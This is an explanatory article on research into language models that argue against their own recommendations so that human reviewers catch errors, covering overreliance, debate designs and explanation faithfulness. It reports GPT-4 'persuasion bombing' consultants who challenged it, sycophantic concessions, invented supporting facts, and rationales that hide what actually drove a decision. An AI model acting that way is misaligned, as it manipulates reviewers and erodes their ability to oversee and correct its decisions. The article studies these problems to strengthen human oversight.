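# Language models that argue against their own recommendations to help human reviewers

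## Why have a model argue against its own recommendation?

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in response to what a user types. Organisations increasingly use AI tools of this kind to propose decisions. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes their use in Australia and New Zealand for jobs such as evaluating funding applications, screening job candidates and reviewing procurement responses. Usually, the model proposes a decision, such as "refuse the claim" (the recommendation), and writes a paragraph or two supporting it (the rationale). A person, the reviewer, then accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. The reviewer is meant to catch the model's mistakes, and for some decisions the law requires one.

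Reviewers often miss those mistakes, and a well-written rationale can make them miss more. One proposed remedy is to have the model also write an opposing case, which is text that argues for a decision other than the recommended one. Suppose an insurer's model recommends refusing a claim for water damage, arguing that the pipe had leaked for months and the policy covers only sudden damage. The opposing case might point out that the plumber's report dates the break to a single night, and that the old stain in the photographs could come from an earlier repair. Reading both is meant to prompt the reviewer to check the plumber's report.

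### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can accept or reject it, so a review has four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| Recommendation is wrong | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Overreliance and underreliance are outcomes, and a good deal of overreliance comes from automation bias, a tendency in the person. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes this bias as a mental shortcut in which people assume that an automated system is more accurate, consistent and reliable than a human, and defer to it.

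Many experiments report how often reviewers agree with the model, and that figure cannot tell the outcomes in the table apart. A little arithmetic helps. Suppose there are only two possible decisions and the model is right with probability *p*. The reviewer accepts right recommendations at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*. The final decision is then right with probability

*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

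If something raises *a* and *b* by the same amount *d*, accuracy changes by *d*(2*p* − 1). If the model is right 70% of the time, accepting both right and wrong recommendations ten percentage points more often raises accuracy by four points. Overreliance is therefore easy to overlook, because deferring more often to a model that is usually right raises accuracy even as the reviewer catches fewer of the errors they were there to catch. Oversight depends on the gap between *a* and *b*, which is how much more often the reviewer accepts right recommendations than wrong ones.

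### What a one-sided rationale does to review

Research from before the current language models gave grounds to doubt that explanations help people tell bad recommendations from good ones, even though a bad recommendation ought to come with bad reasons. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) cites five studies to support the claim that explanations had done little to reduce overreliance. When the system's suggestion was wrong, people on average still decided worse than they would have without it.

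*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment that tested language-model rationales at MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that connects social-impact startups with funding. MIT Solve's staff screen out roughly half of all applications at the first stage. The researchers drew 48 submissions at random from the 531 that entered its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. They had GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, recommend passing or rejecting each one on five criteria, with a rationale of about 200 words per criterion. The 228 evaluators were 72 people with ties to MIT Solve, whom the researchers counted as experts, and 156 students and recent graduates. Each evaluator worked in two of three conditions: no recommendation, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with its rationale. They made 3,002 screening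 decisions in total. The percentages below show how often their decisions matched GPT-4's.

| | No recommendation shown | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4 said pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4 said reject | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

Most of the shift in evaluators' decisions came from the bare recommendation. Adding a rationale increased the shift by two percentage points overall and by about five when GPT-4 advised rejection. The rationale made no difference on the three factual criteria, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage. The other two criteria were matters of judgement, chiefly whether the submission was good enough to deserve an outside reader's time. When GPT-4 rejected a submission on one of those, evaluators who saw the rationale followed its recommendation 12 percentage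 points more often than evaluators who saw only the verdict. Experts and students behaved alike. A likely reason is that evaluators can look up whether a prototype exists but have little to check when a submission is called "not good enough", so they rely more on the rationale.

It is less clear whether the decisions improved, because the published accounts have changed. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that both groups with AI help outperformed unaided screeners, and that adding a rationale did not improve quality over the bare recommendation. In a newer version, which Wright quotes, only the bare recommendation improved decisions. Evaluators who also read rationales rejected substantially more submissions that an expert panel would have advanced. The researchers think the narratives work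 by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". In both versions, the rationale increased compliance without improving decisions over the bare recommendation.

Some features of the set-up limit how far this result generalizes. Evaluators had a two-and-a-half-minute countdown for each submission, which left little time to check anything. Everyone, including the group without recommendations, could open an AI-written summary of the submission. Quality was measured by the opinion of a panel, since nobody yet knows which startups will succeed. The panel had four experts, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the consultancy Okoone.

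Tasks with a known answer avoid that last difficulty. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 online participants short tables of facts about a person. Half judged whether a school student would pass a course, and the other half judged whether an adult earned more than a certain income. All saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. A quarter saw only the prediction. The rest also read an explanation, which the researchers had told the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 judgements, rating their confidence in each and learning immediately afterwards whether they were right.

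Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance on the model, lower accuracy and worsen the match between confidence and correctness. Only the prediction about reliance found any support, and reliance did not rise steadily with persuasiveness. Participants followed the model significantly more often when they read the neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The persuasive version had a similar but weaker effect, and reliance tapered off again with the extreme version, perhaps because readers found its exaggerated prose unconvincing. Neither accuracy nor the match between confidence and correctness differed detectably between the groups.

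Accuracy did not rise, although extra deference to a model that is right about 70% of the time should have raised it slightly. Marusich and colleagues looked for the reason and found that acceptance of wrong predictions had risen as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some conditions more. That is, *a* stayed higher than *b*, but in some conditions the gap between them narrowed. That analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparisons. The study also had no group working without a prediction, and its participants read one fixed text and could not question the model. Even so, it suggests that a plain, neutral paragraph is enough to make people accept more wrong predictions, even without salesmanship.

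Medical studies show a similar asymmetry among laypeople and novice students. In a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant benefit. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Model-written explanations were associated with the largest gain in laypeople's accuracy when the AI was right (about 13%) and the largest loss when it was wrong (about 21%). Physicians did not follow this pattern, presumably because they could judge the skin condition for themselves. The MIT Solve experts had no comparable way to test a verdict of "not good enough", which may be why their expertise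 did not protect them.

This evidence is easy to overstate. Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues reported in 2026 that people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it explained itself, against 37.5% when it gave only a probability of being right. *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts that they kept both figures in their revision that August but reported no significant difference in error recovery across the four kinds of support they tested (p = .055). The evidence as a whole suggests that rationales reliably make people more likely to go along with the AI, and that the harm depends on how easily people can check what it says.

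### Waiting for the reviewer to object

A reviewer who chats with a model can ask whether it is sure. If that worked, the model would not need to attach an opposing case in advance.

To review a recommendation well, a reviewer must first have doubts, and AI advice seems to remove them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always decline to answer. The questions were chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. With the advice available, participants almost stopped saying that they did not know. They were correct about a third as often as participants without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Paying for accuracy and penalising errors helped, but participants still said "I don't know" less often than those without AI.

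Some reviewers also have reasons not to ask. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants played lenders who used an AI's predictions of default, and explanations could reveal that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. The avoidance faded when the explanations were framed as purely financial, so participants seem to have been avoiding evidence of possible discrimination more than explanations in general.

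When a reviewer does push back, a model may try harder to persuade them. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* summarises a study in which 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies. When a consultant questioned a suggestion, GPT-4 typically repeated it with more statistics. When questioned further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and gave new assurances of effort, but kept the same conclusion. If the consultant still persisted, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport, such as apologising for an error while describing it as minor. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

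This evidence comes from one model, now several generations old, and one invented business case. A log of conversations also records the pressure on the consultants more directly than its effect on them, so the claim that people end up giving in needs separate evidence about their final choices. Language models are also prone to the opposite fault, sycophancy, in which they agree too readily with the user. Lane and colleagues list it among the pitfalls of model-written rationales. A reviewer who asks "are you sure?" may therefore get a more forceful argument or a quick concession, and neither is much help in judging whether the recommendation was right.

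Presenting an opposing case with the recommendation avoids part of this problem. Reviewers see the case even if they haven't questioned the recommendation, and because the model is told to argue the other side, it isn't defending an answer that someone has just challenged. Walsh recommends something similar, a separate "judge agent" to criticise another model's output and raise counterpoints. According to Okoone, the researchers behind the MIT Solve experiment also propose testing systems that give reasons both to accept and to reject.

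### Considering the opposite

The idea predates language models and is usually traced to *Considering the Opposite*, a 1984 paper by the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston. They started from an earlier finding that people with firm views on the death penalty become more convinced of those views after reading one study suggesting that executions deter murder and another suggesting that they don't. These readers also tend to judge the study that supports their side to be better research.

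Lord, Lepper and Preston repeated the exercise with different instructions. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if its results had supported the other side. Telling people to be objective did little. Participants who considered the opposite showed far less bias, both in how they rated the studies and in how their attitudes changed. A second experiment looked at the questions people choose to find out whether a stranger has a trait such as extraversion. People tend to pick questions that presuppose the answer. Materials that brought the opposite trait to mind made their questions more balanced than telling them to be fair did.

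Designers conclude that good intentions are a weak defence against bias and that considering a concrete alternative is a better one. That is reasonable, but it supports having a model write the opposing case less directly than it seems to. Participants in the 1984 study were given a test to apply to the evidence, not a finished argument, so they had to consider the other side themselves. A reviewer who is handed a counterargument may skip that thinking. The participants were also correcting a bias towards their own beliefs, while a reviewer who goes along with a model may have no belief of their own about the claim. The model also objects because it was told to, and its objection may not influence a reader the way sincere disagreement does.

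### Checking, or deference to the better text

Two opposing predictions follow. The hopeful one is that the opposing case prompts reviewers to check the recommendation, because it names the facts on which the recommendation could fail and so makes it easier to verify. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* offers some support for this mechanism. It describes research in which people engaged with an explanation when doing so was easier than the task itself, and accepted the AI's answer when it was not. A reviewer who learns that the recommendation depends on the date in the plumber's report can quickly check that date.

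The other prediction is that an opposing case only changes which text the reviewer defers to. The reviewer has two fluent texts but knows no more about the pipe than before, and so sides with the better-written one. A language model can also write a plausible case against a correct recommendation, and correct recommendations usually outnumber incorrect ones.

Suppose a model handles 1,000 claims and gets 900 right, and that reviewers currently accept every recommendation. If reading the opposing cases makes reviewers reject one recommendation in ten, regardless of merit, they correct 10 errors and introduce 90 new ones. If it instead makes them check the claim file, they will still accept most of the 900 right recommendations, because the file supports them, and most of their rejections will be among the 100 wrong ones. These two outcomes would be similar only if the right side were usually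 also the better-written one. Otherwise, an experiment can distinguish them if it reports separate acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations.

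## How is the opposing case produced, and is it a real objection?

An invented benefit claim shows how the designs differ. A woman applies for help with her heating costs, and the agency's model recommends refusing her. The file and the rules contain six relevant facts:

1. Applicants qualify only if their savings are below £10,000 on the day they apply.
2. Money spent shortly before applying still counts as savings, unless the spending was necessary.
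3. She applied on 3 March.
4. Her bank statement for 28 February shows £11,400.
5. An invoice shows that she paid £2,100 for a new boiler on 1 March.
6. In January, a gas engineer had reported that her old boiler was unsafe.

The model's rationale reads: "The applicant has savings of £11,400, which is above the limit of £10,000." A reviewer who compares that sentence with the bank statement will find the figure correct and probably confirm the refusal.

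### Five designs

The simplest design adds a counterargument to the recommendation. The reviewer reads the refusal and its rationale, followed by this counterargument: "The claim should be granted. After paying for the boiler she had £9,300 left, and the engineer's report shows that the payment was necessary."

A two-sided rationale without a verdict contains the same two paragraphs under the headings "Reasons to refuse" and "Reasons to grant", but doesn't indicate which decision the model recommends. Some papers call this a contrastive explanation, which is confusing because a contrastive rationale supports only one side. It explains, for example, why refusing is better than granting.

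A model acting as devil's advocate produces objections to whatever position it has to oppose. If the reviewer writes that the applicant was over the limit, its first question might be on which date she was over it, with more objections as the reviewer answers. If the reviewer had leaned towards granting the claim, the same model's question would have been why she left a dangerous boiler in place from January until two days before she applied.

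In a critique, the model lists flaws: "The rationale relies on a balance from February. It ignores the boiler invoice. No document shows the balance on 3 March." A reviewer could accept all three points and still refuse the claim.

In a debate, two copies of the model answer each other over several turns, one arguing for refusing the application and the other for granting it, and the reviewer acts as judge. The first might argue that the applicant timed the boiler payment to get under the limit. The second might reply that the rule's test is whether the spending was necessary and that the rule doesn't mention her motives.

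| Design | Does the reviewer see a recommendation? | Who or what does the text contradict? | Can the reviewer reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation plus counterargument | Yes | The model's recommendation | Usually not |
| Two-sided rationale without a verdict | No | Each text contradicts the other | Usually not |
| Devil's advocate | Sometimes | The recommendation, the reviewer or a group's majority | Usually |
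| Critique | Usually | The rationale, and not necessarily the decision | Usually not |
| Debate | Usually not | The other debater | In some versions, by asking questions |

These designs are still a small part of how people use language models in decisions. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) sorts 113 papers into 17 roles that a model can play. In the "counterargument" role, which falls under a broader role called "alternative perspectives", the model encourages people to consider the next most plausible decision as the correct one. Eight papers used this role, compared with 19 in which a model explained its own prediction. Many of the eight are medical, since doctors already do something similar in differential diagnosis, where they list other conditions that could explain the same symptoms.

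Two other roles in the review are easy to confuse with the counterargument. A model giving a "second opinion" may agree with the first. A model voicing a "minority opinion" raises views a group has overlooked, even if they are unlikely to be right. Devil's advocates appear under both counterargument and minority opinion, because some argue against the main decision and others support an outnumbered member of a group.

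### Ways of generating the text

The simplest method uses one model and one prompt per side. The system sends the model the file with an instruction such as "explain why this claim should be refused", then sends it again with "refused" changed to "granted". To get a counterargument, the system lets the model choose a decision, then asks for the case against it. Either way, the model writes the opposing text because it was told to, whether or not the file supports that side.

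*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) applied this method to 15 legal disputes that had divided appeal judges. For each side of each dispute, every model wrote five arguments without access to those from the real case and five with access, for a total of 1,200. The paper distinguishes between changing a decision by raising a point the judge had missed, which may improve the decision, and changing it by presenting a case more convincingly, which wins agreement without adding information. The boiler invoice is a missed point. But many routine refusals lack the two strong sides found in disputes that split an appeal court.

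Designers can also include documents in the prompts. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) did this for claims that people had written to fool fact-checkers. For each claim, a search system fetched the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the claim and those paragraphs, and asked it to "explain in a short paragraph why the claim is true". A second prompt replaced "true" with "false". Participants read both explanations side by side, with no verdict.

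When GPT-3.5 judged for itself whether the claims were true, the paragraphs from the search raised its accuracy from 59.5% to 78%. However, for almost a fifth of the claims, the search missed at least some of the sentences needed to settle them. An agency would search the applicant's file and the benefit rules instead of Wikipedia. If the search missed the engineer's report, the case for granting the applicant's claim would lack one of its best facts.

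A third method takes the objection from another model that reached a different conclusion. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tried this with two text classifiers, which are simpler than language models. The classifiers sorted hotel reviews into real and fake, one with about 87% accuracy and the other with about 79%. The researchers selected reviews on which the classifiers disagreed and showed some participants both verdicts, with the words that supported each one highlighted.

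On a yes-or-no question, one of two disagreeing models must be wrong, so the disagreement itself gives the reviewer a reason to look more closely. It also limits how often there can be an objection:

disagreement rate ≤ error rate of model 1 + error rate of model 2.

With error rates of 13% and 21%, these two models could have disagreed on at most 34% of reviews, but they disagreed on only 10%. For the other 90%, there was no objection to show, even where both models had made the same mistake. Reingold and colleagues also describe ways to build a model that disagrees on a chosen case. This supplies an objection where the two models agree, but a disagreement produced on demand is much weaker evidence of an error.

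The second model also has to decide without knowing the first decision. Chappidi and colleagues had GPT-4o read 100 radiology reports for signs of a blood clot in the lungs. In one test they told it that a doctor had found a clot, and in another that a doctor had found none. On six reports, GPT-4o agreed with the doctor both times.

Finally, developers can train a model to object. The model argues for a side, a judge picks the winner, and training makes the winning kinds of argument more likely. In earlier experiments described in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), optimising debaters for persuasiveness helped judges reach the right answer. But the reward still depends on what convinces the judge, so a judge who can't spot an invented fact may reward it. Developers have also trained critics, which list flaws instead of arguing for a side.

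### When there is little to say for the other side

A model told to argue against a plainly correct refusal will either fail to make the case, invent support, or interpret the same evidence differently, and researchers have seen all three.

GPT-3.5 often failed to argue the side it was given. Si and colleagues report several cases in which they asked it why a claim was false and it answered that the claim was true, or the reverse. Participants noticed this, and 26.9% of their explanations of their judgements were that both texts supported the same answer. One false claim was about "the only verified original sled prop" from the film *Citizen Kane*. The supporting text called the claim true, but a participant saw that both texts mentioned more than one sled.

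That kind of failure is useful to a reviewer because it suggests that the model had no good argument for the other side. But a more capable model may write a fluent case for either side, and a designer can suppress the signal with a single instruction. Carro and colleagues, for example, told the models in their debates that they were not allowed to concede.

Newer models still sometimes contradict the result they are asked to explain. When Chappidi and colleagues had GPT-4o explain to a patient why a scan was positive, it wrote in one explanation that the scan showed no signs of clots. They give examples of such contradictions but no count, so the rate is unknown.

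Invented support is harder to notice. Another false claim in the fact-checking study was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. He ranked fifth, and GPT-3.5 said so when asked to refute the claim, but when asked to support it, GPT-3.5 said he ranked third. GPT-3.5 was also asked to refute a true claim, that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. It counted proposals for future missions as visits and argued that having 14 moons contradicts having more than 13. The Wikipedia paragraphs in the prompt prevented none of these errors. A careful reader can easily catch the errors about Neptune, but one who doesn't know baseball has to look up Torre's rank.

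Sometimes, though, the evidence does allow two readings. One radiology report mentioned a small "filling defect" in an artery supplying the lung. GPT-4o called it "indicative" of a clot when it had to defend a positive finding, but wrote that it might not meet the threshold for a diagnosis when it had to defend a negative one. A doctor could learn from the two texts that the diagnosis depends on a threshold. The reviewer of the benefit claim might likewise learn that the decision depends on whether the boiler was necessary. But a model will produce an equally fluent pair when only one reading is tenable, so the reviewer has to work out whether the evidence really supports both.

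### Arguing with and against a prior stance

The text of an argument may reveal that the model would not have chosen the side it is defending. Carro and colleagues tested this on subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) to take a side on each of 300 questions five times, and treated a model's most frequent answer as its prior stance. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model was inconsistent, which left 145.

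Every pair of models debated each question, with three turns of about 200 words per debater. In one format, the two models wrote at the same time and each argued both sides. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, picked the winner. The researchers converted the wins into Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

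*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

o3 had the highest rating in this format (110.7) and Gemini the lowest (−88.3). That gap implies o3 should win about 76% of their debates, and it won 80%. Carro and colleagues then gave each model separate ratings for arguing in line with its prior stance and for arguing against it. All four models had a higher rating when arguing in line with their prior stance. The pattern was similar in consultancy, where a single model argued for one answer while the judge asked questions.

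They also gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for its prior stance and one against, without saying which was which. GPT-5 significantly preferred the arguments against the model's stance for relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < .0001 for each). So the models won more often when they argued for their own stance, but their arguments against it seemed better.

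Carro and colleagues draw their explanation from human psychology. Lying takes people more effort and often leads to longer, more elaborate stories, which readers may mistake for quality. The researchers admit that this may not carry over to language models, and they didn't test it in their experiment.

The judge's own leanings could instead explain much of the pattern. When Haiku judged the same question repeatedly in this format, it sided with the same answer 84.5% of the time, regardless of who was arguing. The debaters also tended to share moral priorities, such as obeying the law over keeping a promise. If Haiku shares them too, a model arguing for its own stance is usually arguing for the side Haiku already prefers, so it would win more often even if its stance had no effect on its writing. The less popular side may also need more evidence and examples to sound reasonable, which would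 account for GPT-5's preferences. The two results may not conflict, because one model judged whole debates and another judged single arguments.

No people judged these arguments, the questions had no correct answers, and the researchers call their measure of belief relatively weak. Still, the study gives reviewers no reason to treat a clear, well-supported opposing case as a sign that the model has grounds for it.

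The researchers also found that when they described a judge whose character clashed with a model's stance and let the model choose a side, it often switched to the judge's. A system that knows the reviewer's opinion should therefore assign the model a side rather than let it choose. When the debaters took turns, Haiku clearly favoured whoever went second in five of the six pairings. If people react as Haiku did, a counterargument that follows the rationale and answers it has the same advantage.

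### Does the opposing case address what drove the recommendation?

An opposing case can be accurate without addressing the model's real reason for its recommendation. Suppose the model refused the benefit claim because of the applicant's postcode but gave her savings as the reason. The counterargument about the boiler would then rebut only the stated reason.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the factors behind the model's decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. An incomplete explanation leaves out a factor that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites a factor that had no influence. The rationale in the postcode example is both incomplete and unsound.

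Incomplete explanations are well documented. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), Turpin and colleagues found that models often justified stereotype-based answers without mentioning the stereotype. Chen and colleagues gave hints to newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that these models seldom disclosed the hints, even when the hints had clearly influenced their answers.

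Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, measured the mismatch in ordinary choices. They had models choose between two options, such as two drugs, that each scored low, medium or high on four attributes, such as efficacy and safety. Neither option was better on everything. From the choices on 400 problems they estimated how much weight a model gave each attribute:

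log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*d*₁ + β₂*d*₂ + β₃*d*₃ + β₄*d*₄.

Here *p* is the probability of choosing option A, each *d* is A's lead over B on one attribute, and each β is the weight of that attribute. The attribute whose β × *d* contributes most to the predicted choice is the inferred driver of the decision.

On 100 new problems, the equation predicted the models' choices 80.4% of the time. When asked which attribute had mattered most, the models named the one inferred from the equation 61% of the time. Random guessing among four attributes would match it 25% of the time, so the models' answers are informative. The models' match rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano choosing software to 85% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies at a higher reasoning setting. The inferred attribute is an estimate, so some mismatches may be errors in the equation rather than in the models' reports.

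Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects. Other models acted as observers and predicted the second answer, with and without the explanation of the first. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

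(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Explanations provided between 11% and 37% of it. They also helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. Yet between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave a preference for not intervening as its reason, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

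A rationale, then, gives some information about why the model decided as it did, but a reviewer can't rely on it in any single case. An opposing case is less directly connected to the model's decision, because it defends one the model did not make. To be faithful, it would have to identify whatever counted against the recommendation when the model made it. In Freedman and Toni's equation, that would be the attribute that most favoured the rejected option. They checked the models' answers only against the attribute inferred to have driven the choice, so their results don't show whether models can report the one that counted most against it.

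A further complication is whether the model writes the opposing case before or after its recommendation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the explanation, since asking a model to explain itself can change its answer. Writing the opposing case first may alter the recommendation, while a case written afterwards played no part in it.

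An unfaithful opposing case can still help the reviewer decide the benefit claim correctly by pointing to a decisive fact, such as the boiler invoice, whatever led the model to refuse. It is much less useful for detecting that the model penalises certain postcodes, because a model that leaves the postcode out of its rationale may well leave it out of the counterargument too.

*ArgLLM-App* (2026) describes a system that makes the opposing arguments part of the decision. A language model generates arguments for and against, each with a numerical strength, and a formal procedure combines the strengths into a verdict. A reviewer who thinks the boiler invoice deserves more weight can raise its strength, add another argument or upload a document, and the system recalculates. The verdict is therefore based on the arguments the reviewer sees, but these can still be wrong, because the language model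 supplies both the arguments and their initial strengths. Such scores also reveal little about a decision that the model has made in the ordinary way. When Freedman and Toni had models score how decisive each attribute was, the top-scoring attribute matched the one inferred to have driven the decision 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as when they simply asked the models which attribute was decisive.

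## Do people who read both sides catch more of the model's mistakes?

In the few experiments that have tested this, people who read both sides usually catch more of the model's mistakes. They also tend to reject more of its correct recommendations. Because most recommendations are correct, a reviewer can catch more mistakes and still make worse decisions overall. Whether reading both sides is worthwhile depends mainly on how often the model is wrong.

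### Fact-checking with both sides

The fact-checking study by Si and colleagues is still one of the clearest tests, although it dates from 2023 and used GPT-3.5. The researchers recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, and checking each claim required at least two separate sentences from Wikipedia. One group of 16 saw only the claims. The other four groups, also of 16, saw the claims with either the ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search, a one-sided explanation from GPT-3.5, a two-sided explanation, or both the paragraphs and the one-sided explanation.

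People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. The Wikipedia paragraphs raised that to 73%, and the one-sided explanation to 74%. Participants needed about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs, so on these averages the explanation looks like the better tool.

It looks much worse once the claims are split by whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right, as it was for 78% of them.

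| What participants saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Two-sided rationale | 73% | 56% | 29 points |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is how much more often participants gave the same answer as GPT-3.5 when it was right than when it was wrong. It applies even to groups that never saw GPT-3.5's verdict, because their answers could still match it.

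When the one-sided explanation was wrong, its readers did worse than people with no help, and worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. Those who caught an error had most often spotted a contradiction. For example, GPT-3.5 rejected a claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

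Readers of the two-sided rationale were right 21 percentage points more often than readers of the one-sided explanation on claims that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, but 14 points less often on claims it had got right. Both differences were statistically significant. Because GPT-3.5 had got 78% of the claims right, overall accuracy was lower with the two-sided rationale. Weighting accuracy on each kind of claim by its share of the total gives about 69% for the two-sided rationale and about 76% for the one-sided explanation (the published average is 74%).

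The gap widened from 22 points to 29, but with 16 people in each group, chance could easily produce a seven-point difference, so this is weak evidence that readers of both sides became slightly more discerning. There is stronger evidence that they sided with GPT-3.5 less often, whether or not it was right. The most common reason they gave for their choices was that one text had seemed more convincing than the other.

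The comparison also changed two things at once. The two-sided rationale added an opposing case, and it hid which answer GPT-3.5 favoured, whereas the one-sided explanation included a verdict. People can't defer to a verdict they haven't seen, so some or all of the 21-point gain may have come from hiding it. Results from the group that read only the Wikipedia paragraphs make this more plausible. That group saw neither a verdict nor an opposing case, and on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong they were right 54% of the time, statistically no different from the two-sided group's 56%. To separate the two changes, the experiment would have needed another group that read both arguments and also saw the verdict.

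### Do one-sided explanations from newer models still mislead?

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models' explanations mislead people as GPT-3.5's did. This matters because an opposing case can help reviewers catch only the mistakes they would otherwise miss.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports, much as Marusich and colleagues found with GPT-4o, that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked facts that an AI had extracted from documents. Those who saw relevant passages did about as well as those who had the full document, and worked faster. Those who read a model-written explanation were also quick, but they trusted the AI too much and were less accurate, a problem that long answers could make worse.

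*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which 208 crowdworkers decided whether to accept an AI's verdict. Some read an explanation of the verdict, some read an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, and some read neither. All could click to open two passages of evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this experiment, reports that the explanations did not increase overreliance. Participants' comments suggest they often used the evidence to see through persuasive but misleading explanations.

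A one-sided explanation can even help people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. When participants saw only the AI's prediction, they agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and recovered from 27.5% of its wrong ones. With a model-written explanation, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of the explanation against the text. Readers had no such text for checking Si and colleagues' claim about Joe Torre's place in baseball history.

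This suggests that an opposing case helps most when a rationale sounds plausible and the reviewer cannot quickly test it. But that is also when the reviewer will find it hardest to tell a sound objection from an unsound one.

### Keeping the recommendation in view

Reingold and colleagues gave 178 people the same 20 hotel reviews and asked which were fake. All participants saw the main classifier's verdicts, eight of which were wrong, so hiding the verdict can't explain the results. One group saw only the verdicts, and a second also saw the words that supported each verdict highlighted. A third group saw all of this plus a note that another model disagreed, with that model's own highlighted words. The last group saw the main classifier's verdicts with highlighting for the words that counted for and against each one.

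People who saw the second model's dissent followed wrong verdicts significantly less often than people who saw a single explanation (p < .001) or one model's evidence for both sides (p = .009). The second comparison shows that the effect didn't come merely from having more to look at. However, the dissent included a second verdict as well as reasons, and participants might have been just as wary if they had seen only the second verdict. The reasons were also only highlighted words, which are much less persuasive than a paragraph of fluent prose.

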